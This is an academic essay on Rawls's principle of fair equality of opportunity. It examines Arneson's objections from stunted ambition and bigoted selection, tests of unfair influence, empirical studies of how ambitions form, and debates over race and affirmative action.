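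People can change their ambitions later. Suppose one of the 320 women comes to want, at thirty, to practise law as much as any man does. She has the same native talent as the men, but she avoided the relevant classes at sixteen, so her prospects are worse. If the principle compares people by their present ambition, her society violates it and owes her a late route into the profession. If it compares them by their ambition over a whole life, she counts as less ambitious than the men, and an upbringing she has rejected still counts against her. Rawls's wording doesn't specify which comparison he meant. The freedom to revise one's ambitions was supposed to justify holding people responsible for them, but under the second comparison that freedom is of little use to her.

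One can also hold people responsible for their ambitions without excusing those who shaped them. A woman who never applied to a law firm has no complaint against the firm for not hiring her, but she may have one against the school that taught her not to apply. Arneson's objection concerns the school. The strength of her complaint depends on what the school did. A teacher who calls law unladylike and a teacher who makes medicine sound thrilling may both leave a class with fewer future lawyers, but only the first seems to have wronged anyone.

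## Which influences on ambition are unfair

Every ambition has outside causes, so influence is not objectionable in itself. The stunted ambition objection therefore needs a test that separates unfair influences from ordinary upbringing.

Philosophers have proposed at least four tests for whether an influence on ambition is unfair: whether it comes from prejudice, whether the person it holds back did nothing to bring it on, whether it lowers that person's standing as a citizen, and whether it makes people stop wanting what they believe they cannot have. These tests give different results in most cases. Under a strict reading of one of them, nothing is wrong with the society Arneson invented as a challenge to Rawls.

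### Four tests

The prejudice test comes from the part of Arneson's amendment that rules out bigotry. But most parents who discourage their daughters bear them no ill will. Lindblom points out in *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* that parents have for centuries taught daughters out of love to aspire to ladylike roles, and that a loving motive does not remove the constraint. The test therefore has to count an influence as unfair if it passes on a certain kind of belief about a group, such as the belief that women are unfit for certain work, whether or not there is any hostility behind it.

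The luck test comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck and not from choice. Luck egalitarians take the distinction between option luck and brute luck from Ronald Dworkin, as Knight explains in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*. Option luck is the result of a gamble that someone took willingly, knowing what might happen. Brute luck is the result of a risk that they did not choose, took unwillingly or did not know about, so a person's childhood is brute luck. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, described the egalitarian's purpose as eliminating "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not reflect choices the sufferer has made, is making or would make. Applied to ambition, the test is whether an influence leaves someone worse off in a way for which they are not responsible. Cohen observed that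 people choose which career to pursue but not always which to prefer, and that this may limit their responsibility for the pursuit.

Luck egalitarians disagree about what "worse off" means. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), Arneson takes it to mean having less opportunity to satisfy the preferences one would have after calm, well-informed reflection. Cohen counted resources as well as welfare. He argued that a man with paralysed legs should get a wheelchair even if a sunny temperament makes him happier than most people who can walk.

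Lindblom's reading of Rawls implies that an influence on ambition is unfair if it undermines someone's standing as an equal citizen. The writer David Edmonds asked why a society should worry about disadvantages that correlate with skin colour but not about those that correlate with toe size. According to Lindblom, the Rawlsian answer is that skin colour has often affected people's social standing, while toe size never has.

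The adaptation test is named after what Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable against utilitarians, who want society to satisfy people's preferences. On their view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* discusses Elster's objection alongside those of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who worry that people who have learned to expect little will report being satisfied with little. Nussbaum and Sen would rather judge a life by what the person is able to do and be. On the adaptation test, an influence on ambition is unfair if it leads people to think less of a goal because they cannot reach it.

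### The tests applied to five cases

The table shows the result of each test for five influences. "Modest callings" refers to a religious community that teaches all its children to prefer a humble trade to a profession. The working-class pupil thinks university is not for people like him, although nobody around him is prejudiced.

| Influence | Prejudice test | Luck test | Standing test | Adaptation test |
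|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid sex roles | Unfair | Unfair, if contented women can still count as worse off | Unfair | Unfair only if girls believe the posts are closed to them |
| Modest callings | Fair | Fair to those who would endorse the teaching | Fair if members remain equals | Depends on why the community came to prize them |
| Working-class pupil | Fair | Unfair | Depends on whether he thinks himself of lower rank | Unfair if he gave up because he thought it out of reach |
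| Inborn lack of drive | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Bedtime stories | Fair | Unfair to children who get none | Fair | Fair |

Rigid sex roles should be an easy case, and the prejudice and standing tests handle it easily. The adaptation test has unexpected trouble with it. That test fits the fox who gives up on grapes he cannot reach, but in Arneson's society no law firm turns a qualified woman away. The girls there lose the ambition to practice law because their teachers have told them that ladies do not become lawyers, even though the career is open to them.

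*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) traces the fault in the fox's change of mind to covert influence, meaning influence that the person affected is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly admit why he calls the grapes sour and still believe that they are. This explains why deliberately adjusting one's wants to fit one's means is harmless, as when a runner with a bad knee takes up swimming. But a girl who has heard every week that law is unladylike knows why she doesn't want to be a lawyer. Covert influence therefore can't be the only fault an upbringing can have, because if it were, a society could improve girls' upbringing by indoctrinating them more openly.

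Khader's broader definition in *Adaptive preferences* avoids this result. On this definition, people have adaptive preferences when they perpetuate, or are content with, their own oppression and deprivation. Khader prefers to define these preferences by the damage to people's well-being rather than by a lack of autonomy, because treating deprived people as lacking autonomy encourages others to discount what they say about their own lives. Her definition covers the girls, but applying it requires first establishing that their position is oppressive, which is much of what a test of unfair influence was supposed to settle.

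Arneson's 1989 version of the luck test has a similar gap. If the homemakers enjoy their lives and would still choose them after calm reflection, their preferences are satisfied, so by this test they have lost no welfare and suffer no disadvantage. Elster's complaint against the utilitarians therefore applies to Arneson too. In a footnote, Arneson accepted that a theory of this sort seems to need an account of healthy preference formation that does not rest on preferences. Cohen's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it counts the women's having less money and fewer good posts as a disadvantage even if they are content.

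Suppose the religious community teaches both boys and girls to prefer modest callings, so that few of its able children apply to university. This teaching passes the prejudice test because it ranks occupations, not people. Lindblom's brief remark on religious belief makes its fairness depend on equal standing. The same teaching could then be harmless in a country where believers are secure as equals, but unfair in one where they already count as second-class citizens and the teaching helps keep them in that position.

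T. M. Scanlon argued against compensating people for preferences they did not choose, suggesting that it would be absurd to demand compensation for having been raised a fundamentalist Protestant rather than a Catholic or an atheist. Arneson replied that the demand may seem absurd because any policy of correcting for religious upbringings would hurt innocent parents far more than it would advance equality. That is a good reason to reject the policy, but it doesn't show that religious upbringing is irrelevant to equality. He imagined someone raised among the Amish who loses their faith, moves to the city and has no idea how to satisfy ordinary secular wants. That person may need more than an equal share of resources, though they would have needed nothing extra if they had kept their faith. Cohen's formula gives a similar result, since a believer who would choose the humble trade anyway suffers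 no involuntary disadvantage. Awkwardly, this means that whether an upbringing is unfair to a child can depend on whether the child later leaves the faith, which nobody can predict when the child is six.

The community's history matters to the adaptation test. If its elders began to praise carpentry only after a hostile state had barred them from the professions, the ambition they passed on may itself be an adaptation to exclusion. Even then, they might be right that carpentry is worthwhile. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing, and it uses the person's own appraisal to tell good ones from bad. This rightly gives authority to a carpenter who knows the history and still thinks the work worthwhile. But it gives the same authority to a woman in an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn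 discusses. She was brought up to obey her husband, does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she were less disobedient. Her reluctance seems a better guide than her own appraisal, which reflects her upbringing.

Tom, a working-class pupil, has the marks for university and his teachers encourage him, but nobody in his family or street has gone, and he assumes that people like him don't go. Nothing in his case is unfair under the prejudice test, and this is the test's greatest weakness. If Gomberg is right that role models alone can weaken the motivation of working-class children, those children have no complaint under the test, however wide the class gap becomes.

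Tom has a claim under the luck test, and what he can claim follows from Cohen's rules. Someone who could have avoided a disadvantage can claim nothing. Someone who could not have avoided it, but could now overcome it, can ask society to subsidise the effort, though not normally to pay them for leaving things as they are. Tom should therefore get campus visits and a mentor rather than money. Arneson's paper supports this by separating two meanings of the claim that people are responsible for their preferences. It is always false that a person's preferences arose from factors wholly within their control, but often true that they could now change those preferences with some effort or sacrifice, which society can help with.

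The standing and adaptation tests both depend on how Tom thinks about university. If he sees it as a place for his betters, he has absorbed a belief about rank and his equal standing has suffered, but not if he has simply never pictured himself there. He resembles the fox if he stopped wanting a place because he thought he would never get one, but not if the idea never occurred to him. A school would find these differences hard to detect, and Tom himself might not know which description fits him.

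Tom's case also suggests that some of the tests are compatible. He can have a claim to help even though nobody has wronged him, while a girl whose teachers call her unfit for law also has a complaint against those teachers. The prejudice test identifies wrongs like hers, and the luck test picks out bad luck whose burdens others may have reason to share. Either test can support Arneson's objection to Rawls, but a state that aimed only to remove bigotry would do nothing for Tom.

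**Inborn lack of drive.** Tom's brother has the same talent and the same home but was born with little energy or persistence. This is unfair only under the luck test, because genes are as much a matter of brute luck as neighbourhoods are. An essay in Boston Review imagines a parent with several children, one of whom has inborn mood swings that make it harder to carry out plans or succeed at school. It suggests that equality of opportunity may well require the parent to spend more time with that child. In a 1995 postscript to his paper, Arneson treated willpower in much the same way. He held that people who differ only in native willpower have equal opportunity when equal good-faith efforts would bring them all the same expected welfare. Compulsory saving for old age is one of his examples of a policy that helps the short-sighted catch up with the prudent.

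This verdict is a problem for anyone who wants to keep Rawls's principle. If Samantha, the student who missed a college place because she avoided the work, was born idle, the luck test gives her a claim to extra help, and "the same ambition" is no longer a neutral basis for comparing people. Arneson conceded that it is hard to separate the prudence people are born with from the prudence they earn by working on their character. He added that if nobody is ever responsible for anything, equal opportunity for welfare becomes equal welfare. Cohen said that if egalitarians were "up to our necks in the free will problem", that was tough luck. But he also argued that choices can be more or less genuine, so a theory of justice need not classify each one as simply genuine or not. The more a person knew when choosing, the weaker their complaint, so a pupil who turns down university after visiting three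 of them has less to complain about than Tom.

Helping people who lack drive may also insult them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that luck egalitarians compensate people for being inferior, and that official judgments of inferiority stigmatise the people they are meant to help. A letter certifying a sixteen-year-old's low inborn drive, for example, would probably hurt him. Knight replies that a sensible luck egalitarian would take the stigma into account and withhold help that did more harm than good. Knight also objects that Anderson's own ideal, democratic equality, gives no weight to unchosen inequalities once all citizens have reached a basic minimum. The standing test may have the same fault, since Tom and his brother may be secure as citizens and still have much worse prospects than equally talented boys across town.

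### Bedtime stories and private schools

Some parents read to their children every night and others never do. Suppose the stories make a child both more articulate and more ambitious. Rawls's formula forbids the advantage in skill but permits the one in ambition. On the luck test, both are unfair to a child who hears no stories, because no child chooses their parents.

Cohen separated the question of what people should have equal amounts of from the question of how far other values, including family life, limit the pursuit of equality. On this view, calling bedtime reading unfair means that there is a reason to correct its effects, but stronger reasons may outweigh it, and Cohen did not conclude that the state should interfere.

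Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have tried to assess how strong the reasons for protecting the family are. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, parents have a legitimate interest in acting for their children's sake, in expressing themselves through how they raise their children, and in a kind of friendship that exists only between parent and child. Reading bedtime stories is essential to these goods, but paying for an expensive private school is not, so a government could discourage, tax or even prohibit such payments without damaging the relationship.

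The distinction works well for advantages that parents buy, but less well for ambition. Passing on values seems more like telling a child a story than paying school fees. A devout father who teaches his daughter to prefer a modest calling is sharing what matters most to him. A father who teaches his daughter that law is for men believes he is doing the same. If intimacy were enough to protect an influence, it would protect both. Brighouse and Swift's account can help a state decide which unfair influences to leave alone, but the state still needs one of the other tests to identify which influences are unfair.

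Arneson replies that parents need not give anything up if public aid to other children offsets whatever they do. Besides meeting the cost, the agencies giving this aid would have to know what parents were doing, even in secret, and the monitoring might invade family life more than a ban on tutors would. A council can hire a tennis coach for other children, but it is less obvious how it could offset the ambition a child gains from a mother who takes it for granted that the child could be a judge.

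### Evidence on how ambitions form

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, suggests part of an answer. It linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Among New York City pupils, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention rates between those from high-income and low-income families. Children who moved to an area with many inventors when young were more likely to invent, and tended to do so in the same fields as their neighbours. Girls were more likely to patent in a field if women in their area did so, but male inventors had no such effect on them.

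Better schools or richer neighbourhoods do not easily explain the last result, since they would presumably help girls whatever the sex of the local inventors. The result fits the idea that children come to want the careers they see people like themselves pursuing. But patents record success rather than desire, and an inventor next door may offer useful contacts as well as an example. Test scores at eight also do not measure native talent, because eight years of upbringing have already affected them. If poverty has lowered poor children's scores, comparing rich and poor children with equal scores will understate the gap between those born with equal potential.

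Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian came closer to measuring ambition itself in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017). They told 96 American children aged five to seven a story about someone "really, really smart" and asked them to pick that person from pictures of men and women. At five, boys and girls chose their own sex about equally often. At six and seven, girls did so less often than boys, even though girls of that age did not think girls got worse marks at school. In another experiment, 64 children aged six and seven heard about two unfamiliar games, one for very smart children and one for children who try very hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the game for smart children, and about equally interested in the other.

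The samples were small and mostly middle-class, the researchers did not match the children by ability, and a game is very different from a career. The belief also seems to vary between countries, since Mako Okanda and colleagues (2022) found signs of it in Japanese children only at around seven. Still, the American result is a difficulty for the prejudice test, because a six-year-old can pick up the belief that brilliance is male without any particular adult teaching it to her. It is less of a difficulty for the standing test, which depends on what the belief does to girls and not on who started it.

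*Closing the Gap* (2021), an experiment by Susan Dynarski and colleagues, bears most directly on Tom. It involved about 4,000 low-income Michigan pupils with strong academic records. Pupils at randomly chosen schools received a letter promising free tuition at the University of Michigan if they won admission. The promise was worth little extra money, because most of them would have qualified for similar grants anyway. Yet 68% of those who received the letter applied, compared with 26% of those who didn't, and 27% enrolled, compared with 12%.

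The letter came close to testing whether pupils would still pass up a place once they knew they could afford it. Many able pupils applied who would otherwise not have, which suggests that a mistaken belief about what was available had been holding them back. But the letter may also have worked by flattering them or sparing them paperwork, and pupils can apply without wanting to go. Almost a third of those with the guarantee still did not apply. Some may have wanted a different life, and others may have stopped wanting a place long before the letter came.

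## The objection from bigoted selection

The Michigan letter reached pupils who would otherwise not have applied. In selection by bigotry, qualified people do apply, but they lose the post because the selector is prejudiced against their group. If a principle of equal opportunity forbids anything, it should forbid this. But Rawls's formula compares people's overall prospects, so it can permit bigoted selection when prejudices that work in opposite directions leave those prospects equal.

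### How biased choices cancel out

Arneson's 2002 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a society divided equally between two hostile groups with the same economic resources. Members of each group discriminate in favour of their own side at every opportunity, regardless of qualifications, so every selection violates formal equality of opportunity. But people may gain from their own group's bias what they lose from the other group's. If so, people with the same native talent and the same ambition still have the same prospects. Arneson adds that men and women could produce the same result by discriminating against each other.

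Arneson uses this case to distinguish two versions of the principle, not to refute Rawls. His complaint in the 1999 article that the principle is too weak was about prejudice in upbringing, and the word "bigotry" in his proposed amendment referred to the same thing. The objection from bigoted selection combines the later case with the earlier complaint: a principle of equal opportunity is too weak if a society of bigots can satisfy it.

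In a constructed example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all equally talented, ambitious and qualified. Each group's members run firms with 50 good posts in total and hire only from their own group. Every applicant has a 50% chance of a good post, so the society satisfies Rawls's formula even though every employer is a bigot. The table compares this society with three variations.

| Posts at A's firms | Posts at B's firms | How the firms hire | Chance for members of A | Chance for members of B |
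|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Both hire only their own | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | Both hire only their own | 80% | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | Both hire fairly | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | A's hire only their own, B's hire fairly | 67% | 33% |

The employers in the second row are no more bigoted than those in the first, but their society violates the formula because A's firms have more posts to give. The formula therefore rules out the imbalance, not the bigotry. The society could satisfy it if all the firms started hiring fairly, as in the third row, or equally well if A's owners handed over firms with 30 posts to B's owners and everyone went on discriminating. The second remedy resembles the old American doctrine of "separate but equal", except that the two sides would actually be equal.

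The fourth row, in which B's firms have stopped discriminating but A's have not, is even more awkward for the formula. A's firms fill their 50 posts with members of A, and the remaining 50 members of A compete on equal terms with B's 100 applicants for the other 50 posts. One in three of these candidates succeeds, so about 67 members of A and 33 members of B get good posts. The society satisfied the formula when every firm discriminated but violates it now that half have stopped, so anyone who cared only about the formula would have to advise B's firms to start discriminating again.

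Biases will rarely cancel so neatly, and equal totals may not be enough. Suppose A's members own all the hospitals and B's members own all the law firms, with 50 posts in each profession. Half the applicants in each group want to be doctors and half want to be lawyers. Every aspiring doctor in A succeeds and every aspiring lawyer fails, while the reverse happens in B. Half of each group still gets a good post. But Arneson's statement of the principle requires people with the same ambition to become Wall Street lawyers to have the same prospects of doing so, which they don't here. The biases have to cancel within each career, unless all good posts count as interchangeable.

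The groups need not be the same size. If A has 180 applicants and 90 posts, and B has 20 applicants and 10 posts, everyone again has a 50% chance. But a member of B can try for only ten of the society's hundred posts, and a single bankruptcy among B's firms could make the odds unequal. People can therefore have equal odds despite large differences in how many employers will consider them and how secure those odds are.

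The objection still stands, because it needs only a possible society where the biases cancel. But these points show that it matters less in practice than the objection from stunted ambition, since many real societies have taught girls to want less and few have had two groups of bigots with exactly equal power.

### Must positions also be open to all?

The obvious reply is that Rawls never meant equal prospects to be enough. Arneson calls the principle "freestanding" when someone adopts it by itself, and "inclusive" when it also contains formal equality of opportunity. On the inclusive reading, a firm run by members of A violates the principle if it rejects a member of B for belonging to B, whatever B's firms do. Arneson adopts the inclusive reading for the rest of his entry.

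Rawls's texts support reading fair equality of opportunity as including a formal requirement. His second principle requires positions to be "open to all", and he introduces fair opportunity as "adding to the requirement of careers open to talents the further condition" of a fair chance to attain them. The political theorist Robert Taylor (2009), in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*, finds two components in the principle. The formal component forbids monopolies, such as closed-shop unions, and arbitrary discrimination by the state and private employers. The substantive component gives everyone a fair chance to compete, whatever their social circumstances.

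Taylor also argues that the formal component has lexical priority over the substantive one, at least in a just society. He admits that Rawls never explicitly ranked the two. His best evidence is that Rawls's *Restatement* counts formal equality among the "constitutional essentials", the matters that a constitution must settle first, and leaves fair opportunity to later legislation. If Taylor is right, every selection must be free of bias before anyone compares prospects, so nobody may weigh one bias against another.

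This reply succeeds as a defence of Rawls. It has stronger textual support than Lindblom's reply about stunted ambition, because the requirement of open positions is part of the principle's wording, whereas Lindblom had to infer a requirement about upbringing from Rawls's wider aims. But the reply gives up any claim that equal prospects are sufficient. In the first row of the table, people with the same talent and ambition have equal prospects, so the case violates only the separate requirement of open positions.

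Gideon Elford's newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to explain why a society can meet one demand without meeting the other. Elford calls a conception of equal opportunity deontic if it constrains each decision about who gets a position, and telic if it describes a state of society as a whole, such as one where class does not affect anyone's overall prospects. Formal equality is usually deontic, and Rawls's formula is telic. Wrongful decisions can add up to an acceptable overall state, and proper decisions can add up to a bad one, as in the warrior society.

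The two kinds of demand can still support each other. Elford mentions the view that a society should prohibit sex discrimination in hiring because such discrimination would lower one sex's prospects. That reason no longer applies when two biases cancel out. He also mentions the view that universities should choose the best-qualified candidates only if everyone has had an equal opportunity to become qualified. On this view, the constraint on selection depends on the state of society, the reverse of Taylor's ranking.

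Rawls had his own reason to want both. He hoped that fair opportunity would make the economy a case of pure procedural justice, in which no independent standard defines the right result, and a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. Taylor stresses Rawls's further condition that the result is fair only if the procedure was "actually carried out". In the first row of the table, fifty members of each group get posts, the same split that honest hiring would have produced on average. But no honest competition took place, so the result does not count as fair on this view.

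This gives the inclusive reading a rationale beyond handling one awkward example, but the formula still cannot stand by itself. A defender of the freestanding reading could answer that double bigotry is a fair procedure because, like a lottery, it gives every talented and ambitious applicant the same odds. To explain why equal odds are not enough, one has to appeal again to formal equality, the idea that selectors owe each applicant a judgment on the merits.

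### Basic liberties and self-respect

Rawls's theory contains other values that might condemn bigotry that cancels out. The basic liberties may do so, and they rank above everything else in the theory. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle* (2004) examines how far they protect people against discrimination. They clearly exclude slavery, apartheid and any rule that gives only one race the vote. But the first principle guarantees the liberties only in form, except for political liberty, whose real worth to citizens Rawls also protects. A landlord, bank or employer who turns people away because of their race leaves them as free as before to speak, vote and worship.

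Shiffrin finds no provision in the two principles that directly condemns the treatment of Rosa Parks and the many other African Americans whom bus companies sent to the back of the bus. The same treatment could occur in the hostile society, where A's buses could seat members of B at the back and B's buses could do the same to members of A. This would not change anyone's career prospects or formal liberties, and the two groups would humiliate each other equally.

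One might derive a ban on discrimination from the liberties that protect the integrity of the person and the rule of law, since arbitrary treatment seems to violate both. Shiffrin would argue for this if she were helping to draft a constitution, but she thinks it is a weak interpretation of Rawls. His examples concern physical security, honest courts and protection from abuses such as psychological torture. The rule of law also binds only the state and its legal system, but many bus companies, hotels and lunch counters are privately owned, as are the firms in the example.

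Self-respect comes closer to explaining what is wrong with bigotry. Arneson's 2002 entry contrasts group discrimination with mere whim. An employer who refuses to hire people with brown hair denies them a job but probably does them little further psychological harm, and they are unlikely to face the same whim again. Rejection for belonging to a group that has been oppressed is likely to wound a person's dignity and tends to happen repeatedly. Taylor also grounds formal equality in self-respect. In his view, using race or sex to fill positions marks some citizens as inferiors, much as denying them the vote would.

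These arguments are strongest when only one group despises the other. In the hostile society, neither group ranks below the other. A member of A whom B's firms reject belongs to a community that holds half the good posts and despises B just as much in return. This person may be angry without feeling degraded. If self-respect depends mainly on a secure place among people who value one's abilities, it may survive in the hostile society, the case where the argument most depends on its being lost.

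Lindblom's account of equal citizenship handles the case better, because it concerns how citizens regard each other and not just how they regard themselves. The members of A and B do not regard each other as equals, even if they have the same rights and odds. Lindblom's *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* discusses a society in which nobody hires anyone of a different background or identity, and replies that it would be troubling by the standards of both fair opportunity and common sense.

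But Lindblom's test does not forbid the same things as formal equality. He thinks that in a society where everyone's equal status was secure, firms that hired only gay people or only straight people would be unobjectionable, though there would be little use for them. Formal equality would still forbid such firms, since their posts would not be open to all, although both tests condemn the hostile society. A Rawlsian who relies on equal citizenship therefore has a good objection to cancelling bigotry, but it rests on the attitudes behind the hiring and the effects on people's standing, not on equal prospects or open positions.

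### Does the principle apply to race?

The argument so far has assumed Arneson's broad reading of the principle. If the principle compares only classes of origin, as Rawls's wording in the *Restatement* suggests, racial bigotry can exist without violating it even when the effects of that bigotry do not cancel out.

In another constructed example, a society has 100 talented and ambitious people from rich families and 100 from poor ones, and each class is half white and half Black. Employers in every trade prefer whites. From each class, they hire 40 of the 50 white candidates and 10 of the 50 Black candidates. Half the candidates from each class succeed, so class of origin makes no difference, but a white candidate is four times as likely to succeed as a Black one. Race and class would soon overlap, because most successful parents would be white and their children would start life richer.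 Some effects of the bigotry would then begin to count as violations of a class-only principle, but only a generation after the bigoted hiring.

Shiffrin finds it strange that a theory with Rawls's commitments should leave room for this doubt. Rawls cited the wrongness of racial discrimination as a model of a settled moral conviction, and he repeatedly discussed the injustice of slavery. But his two principles contain no general rule against discrimination and nothing like the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause or the Civil Rights Acts. Rawls's stated motive for fair equality of opportunity was class, but she accepts that it would in practice exclude many of the worst forms of racial discrimination.

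Shiffrin goes further and calls employment discrimination "obviously incompatible" with fair opportunity. This is true of one-sided discrimination on the broad reading and of all discrimination on the inclusive reading, but not of the freestanding principle, as the first row of the table shows. Her main complaint does not depend on this point. Even where fair opportunity forbids discrimination, it does so to keep access to jobs fair. If a society insulated its schools and workplaces well enough, racial discrimination in shops and on buses might not harm anyone's career. Shiffrin thinks the offence of discrimination is more basic than its effect on careers, and that a theory of justice should therefore forbid it directly.

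Shiffrin proposes adding an explicit rule against discrimination to the first principle, with the same priority as the basic liberties. She argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would want this rule. They already protect themselves against governments and dominant religions because they know that governments tend to abuse power and dominant religions tend to persecute. They should be equally wary of the human tendency to define some groups as outsiders and dominate them. She imagines racists who would work harder if they could refuse to serve certain customers, and a government that gives the extra output to the people they turn away. The victims might end up richer than under any other arrangement, which might satisfy the difference principle, but Shiffrin considers it unthinkable to permit this.

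Her test case resembles the hostile society. In both, a benefit elsewhere offsets a wrong, and a standard that measures only the total misses the wrong. Shiffrin's rule would condemn the bigoted firms without any calculation of odds. But she acknowledges that lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule binds private clubs as well as employers, and how to reconcile a ban on racial harassment at work with freedom of speech.

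The philosopher Tommie Shelby replies in *Race and Social Justice* (2004), published in the same issue of the *Fordham Law Review*, that Rawls's theory already provides what Shiffrin wants. Shelby argues that Rawls would not allow racial discrimination in a constitutional democracy even if it benefited the victims, because equal citizenship and fair opportunity would exclude it before anyone considered the difference principle. He also reads fair opportunity as protecting people from disadvantages of race as well as class, and quotes Rawls's requirement of "roughly equal prospects of culture and achievement" in "all sectors of society".

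Shelby relies partly on what Rawls called formal justice, the impartial and consistent administration of institutions. If racial prejudice regularly leads officials to misapply the rules, the institution is unjust in practice, however good its rules are. Shelby offers this as one definition of institutional racism, and it covers unconscious bias as well as hatred. It explains clearly what is wrong with a court that applies fair laws unfairly, but it is less help with A's firms, which apply a rule of hiring only members of A with perfect consistency. Condemning that rule requires a further principle, such as open positions. Shiffrin similarly notes that Rawls entertained conceptions of formal justice compatible with "the most arbitrary forms of discrimination".

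Shelby's other main argument concerns the order in which a society applies Rawls's principles. After choosing the principles, the parties behind the veil become delegates to a constitutional convention. They still do not know their race or class, but they now learn general facts about their society. If they learn that it has a history of racism, or that many of its members hold racist beliefs, they will choose explicit constitutional protections. Delegates from the hostile society would learn that two groups refuse to hire each other and, not knowing which group they belonged to, would have good reason to prohibit the practice.

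This seems right as a prediction of what prudent delegates would do, but Shiffrin's worry is about what they are entitled to do. The constitution is supposed to implement the principles of justice. If those principles contained only equal liberties and equal prospects, the hostile society would already meet them, and the delegates would have no injustice to correct. If the principles also include open positions, the delegates can act, but only because the inclusive reading already prohibits the discrimination. Shelby's sequence explains why a particular constitution should mention race, but it does not supply the underlying ban on discrimination.

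Shelby also doubts that a general rule against discrimination would have much content. In his view, discrimination always targets a particular group that others wrongly treat as inferior or incompetent, and the targeted groups vary between societies. This is a fair reason not to mention race in principles meant for every society, but a weaker reason to reject a general rule. Freedom of conscience is also a general principle, even though each case of religious persecution targets a particular religion.

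### Repairing injustice

Charles Mills, who wrote *The Racial Contract* (1997), had a deeper complaint. Shelby counts him among the critics who doubt that Rawls's approach can illuminate racial injustice at all, because Rawls wrote so little about race and concentrated on ideal theory. Ideal theory studies a society in which everyone accepts and complies with the principles of justice. It describes the goal but offers little guidance on how to repair the damage in a society that has violated those principles for centuries. Mills also argued that classical social contract theorists, such as Locke and Kant, professed the equality of all persons while tacitly counting only white people, and chiefly white men, as full persons. He wanted political philosophy to engage seriously with the history of white supremacy.

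Shelby rejects the charge of tacit exclusion against Rawls. Rawls wrote that no race lacks the capacities that entitle people to equal justice, and the veil of ignorance hides people's race so that no one can choose principles to favour their own. But Shelby concedes that many of the most urgent racial questions, including compensation for past wrongs and how to address continuing discrimination in housing and employment, belong to a part of the theory that Rawls scarcely developed.

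Shelby answers that fair equality of opportunity would itself undo much of the damage. Implementing it in the United States would require at least a considerable redistribution of wealth, more opportunities in education and employment, and aggressive measures against discrimination. The descendant of an enslaved family might never know how rich they would have been without slavery, but they could be sure of having about the same prospects as anyone else with similar gifts and motivation. Shelby suggests that this might even lead some people to reconsider their claims to reparations.

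The phrase "similar gifts and motivation" limits this answer. If some children have learned from a history of racism to expect little, equal prospects for the equally motivated will not repair that part of the damage, as Arneson's objection from stunted ambition implies. Shiffrin observes in a footnote that Arneson's point about girls might also apply to racial upbringing, though she thinks schools could hardly provide the education the principle requires without also combating the stereotypes. Equal prospects for the next generation also do nothing for a sixty-year-old woman whom bigots kept out of her profession. Shelby has shown that the principle would require large reforms, but Mills can fairly reply that reforming a society is different from making amends to its victims.

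Taylor has worked out what the principle implies for affirmative action as a remedy. He takes the goal to be a colour-blind and gender-blind society, sets aside arguments based on reparations and diversity, and adapts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's list of five kinds of measure.

| Measure | In a just society | Where discrimination and its effects persist |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that ban and punish discrimination | Required | Required |
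| Monitoring of employers, outreach, sensitivity training | Only in special circumstances | Permitted and probably required |
| Training, mentoring or funds for a disadvantaged group | Forbidden | Permitted and even required |
| Extra points for a disadvantaged group in selection | Forbidden | Forbidden, with rare exceptions |
| Fixed quotas | Forbidden | Forbidden, with rare exceptions |

In the fourth row of the earlier table, A's firms still discriminate and B's firms hire fairly, so members of A have twice the chance of members of B. The freestanding reading allows B's firms to restore equality by favouring their own group, whereas the inclusive reading treats two biased selections as worse than one. Arneson's 2002 entry notes that both views have supporters in the debate about quotas. Some people defend quotas as a way to offset unacknowledged discrimination, while others hold that one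 must never discriminate by race or sex, even to increase equality of opportunity in the long run. The inclusive reading answers the objection from bigoted selection, but it also counts against using one biased selection to offset another.

Taylor allows exceptions to the ban on biased selection. In an unjust society, he argues, departures from the letter of formal equality are permissible if they are temporary, help bring about a just society and respect the spirit of the ideal. Special training meets these conditions because it takes place before the competition starts. Using an image from Lyndon Johnson, he compares such training to taking the weights off a runner's legs. Extra points are like moving that runner's starting line forward.

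Points and quotas are supposed to produce the result that a fair competition would have produced. He objects that, under pure procedural justice, nobody can know that result until a fair competition has taken place. To decide whether a Black applicant should get 4, 7 or 15 extra points out of 100, selectors have to guess what share of places the group ought to have. One can calculate the right correction for groups A and B because the example stipulates that they are equally talented and ambitious, but real groups may want different careers for innocent reasons. Taylor points out that Jews are overrepresented among American professors despite a long history of persecution, so an unequal share does not by itself prove an unfair advantage.

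Taylor expresses the risk as a probability. Let *x* be a group's current share of an occupation and *m* the best estimate of its share in a just society. A quota that raises the share from *x* to *m* does harm if the true just share is below the midpoint, (*x* + *m*)/2, and therefore closer to *x* than to *m*. If, for example, the current share is 10%, the estimate is 20%, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the quota has about a 16% chance of moving the society further from justice. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance is about 31%.

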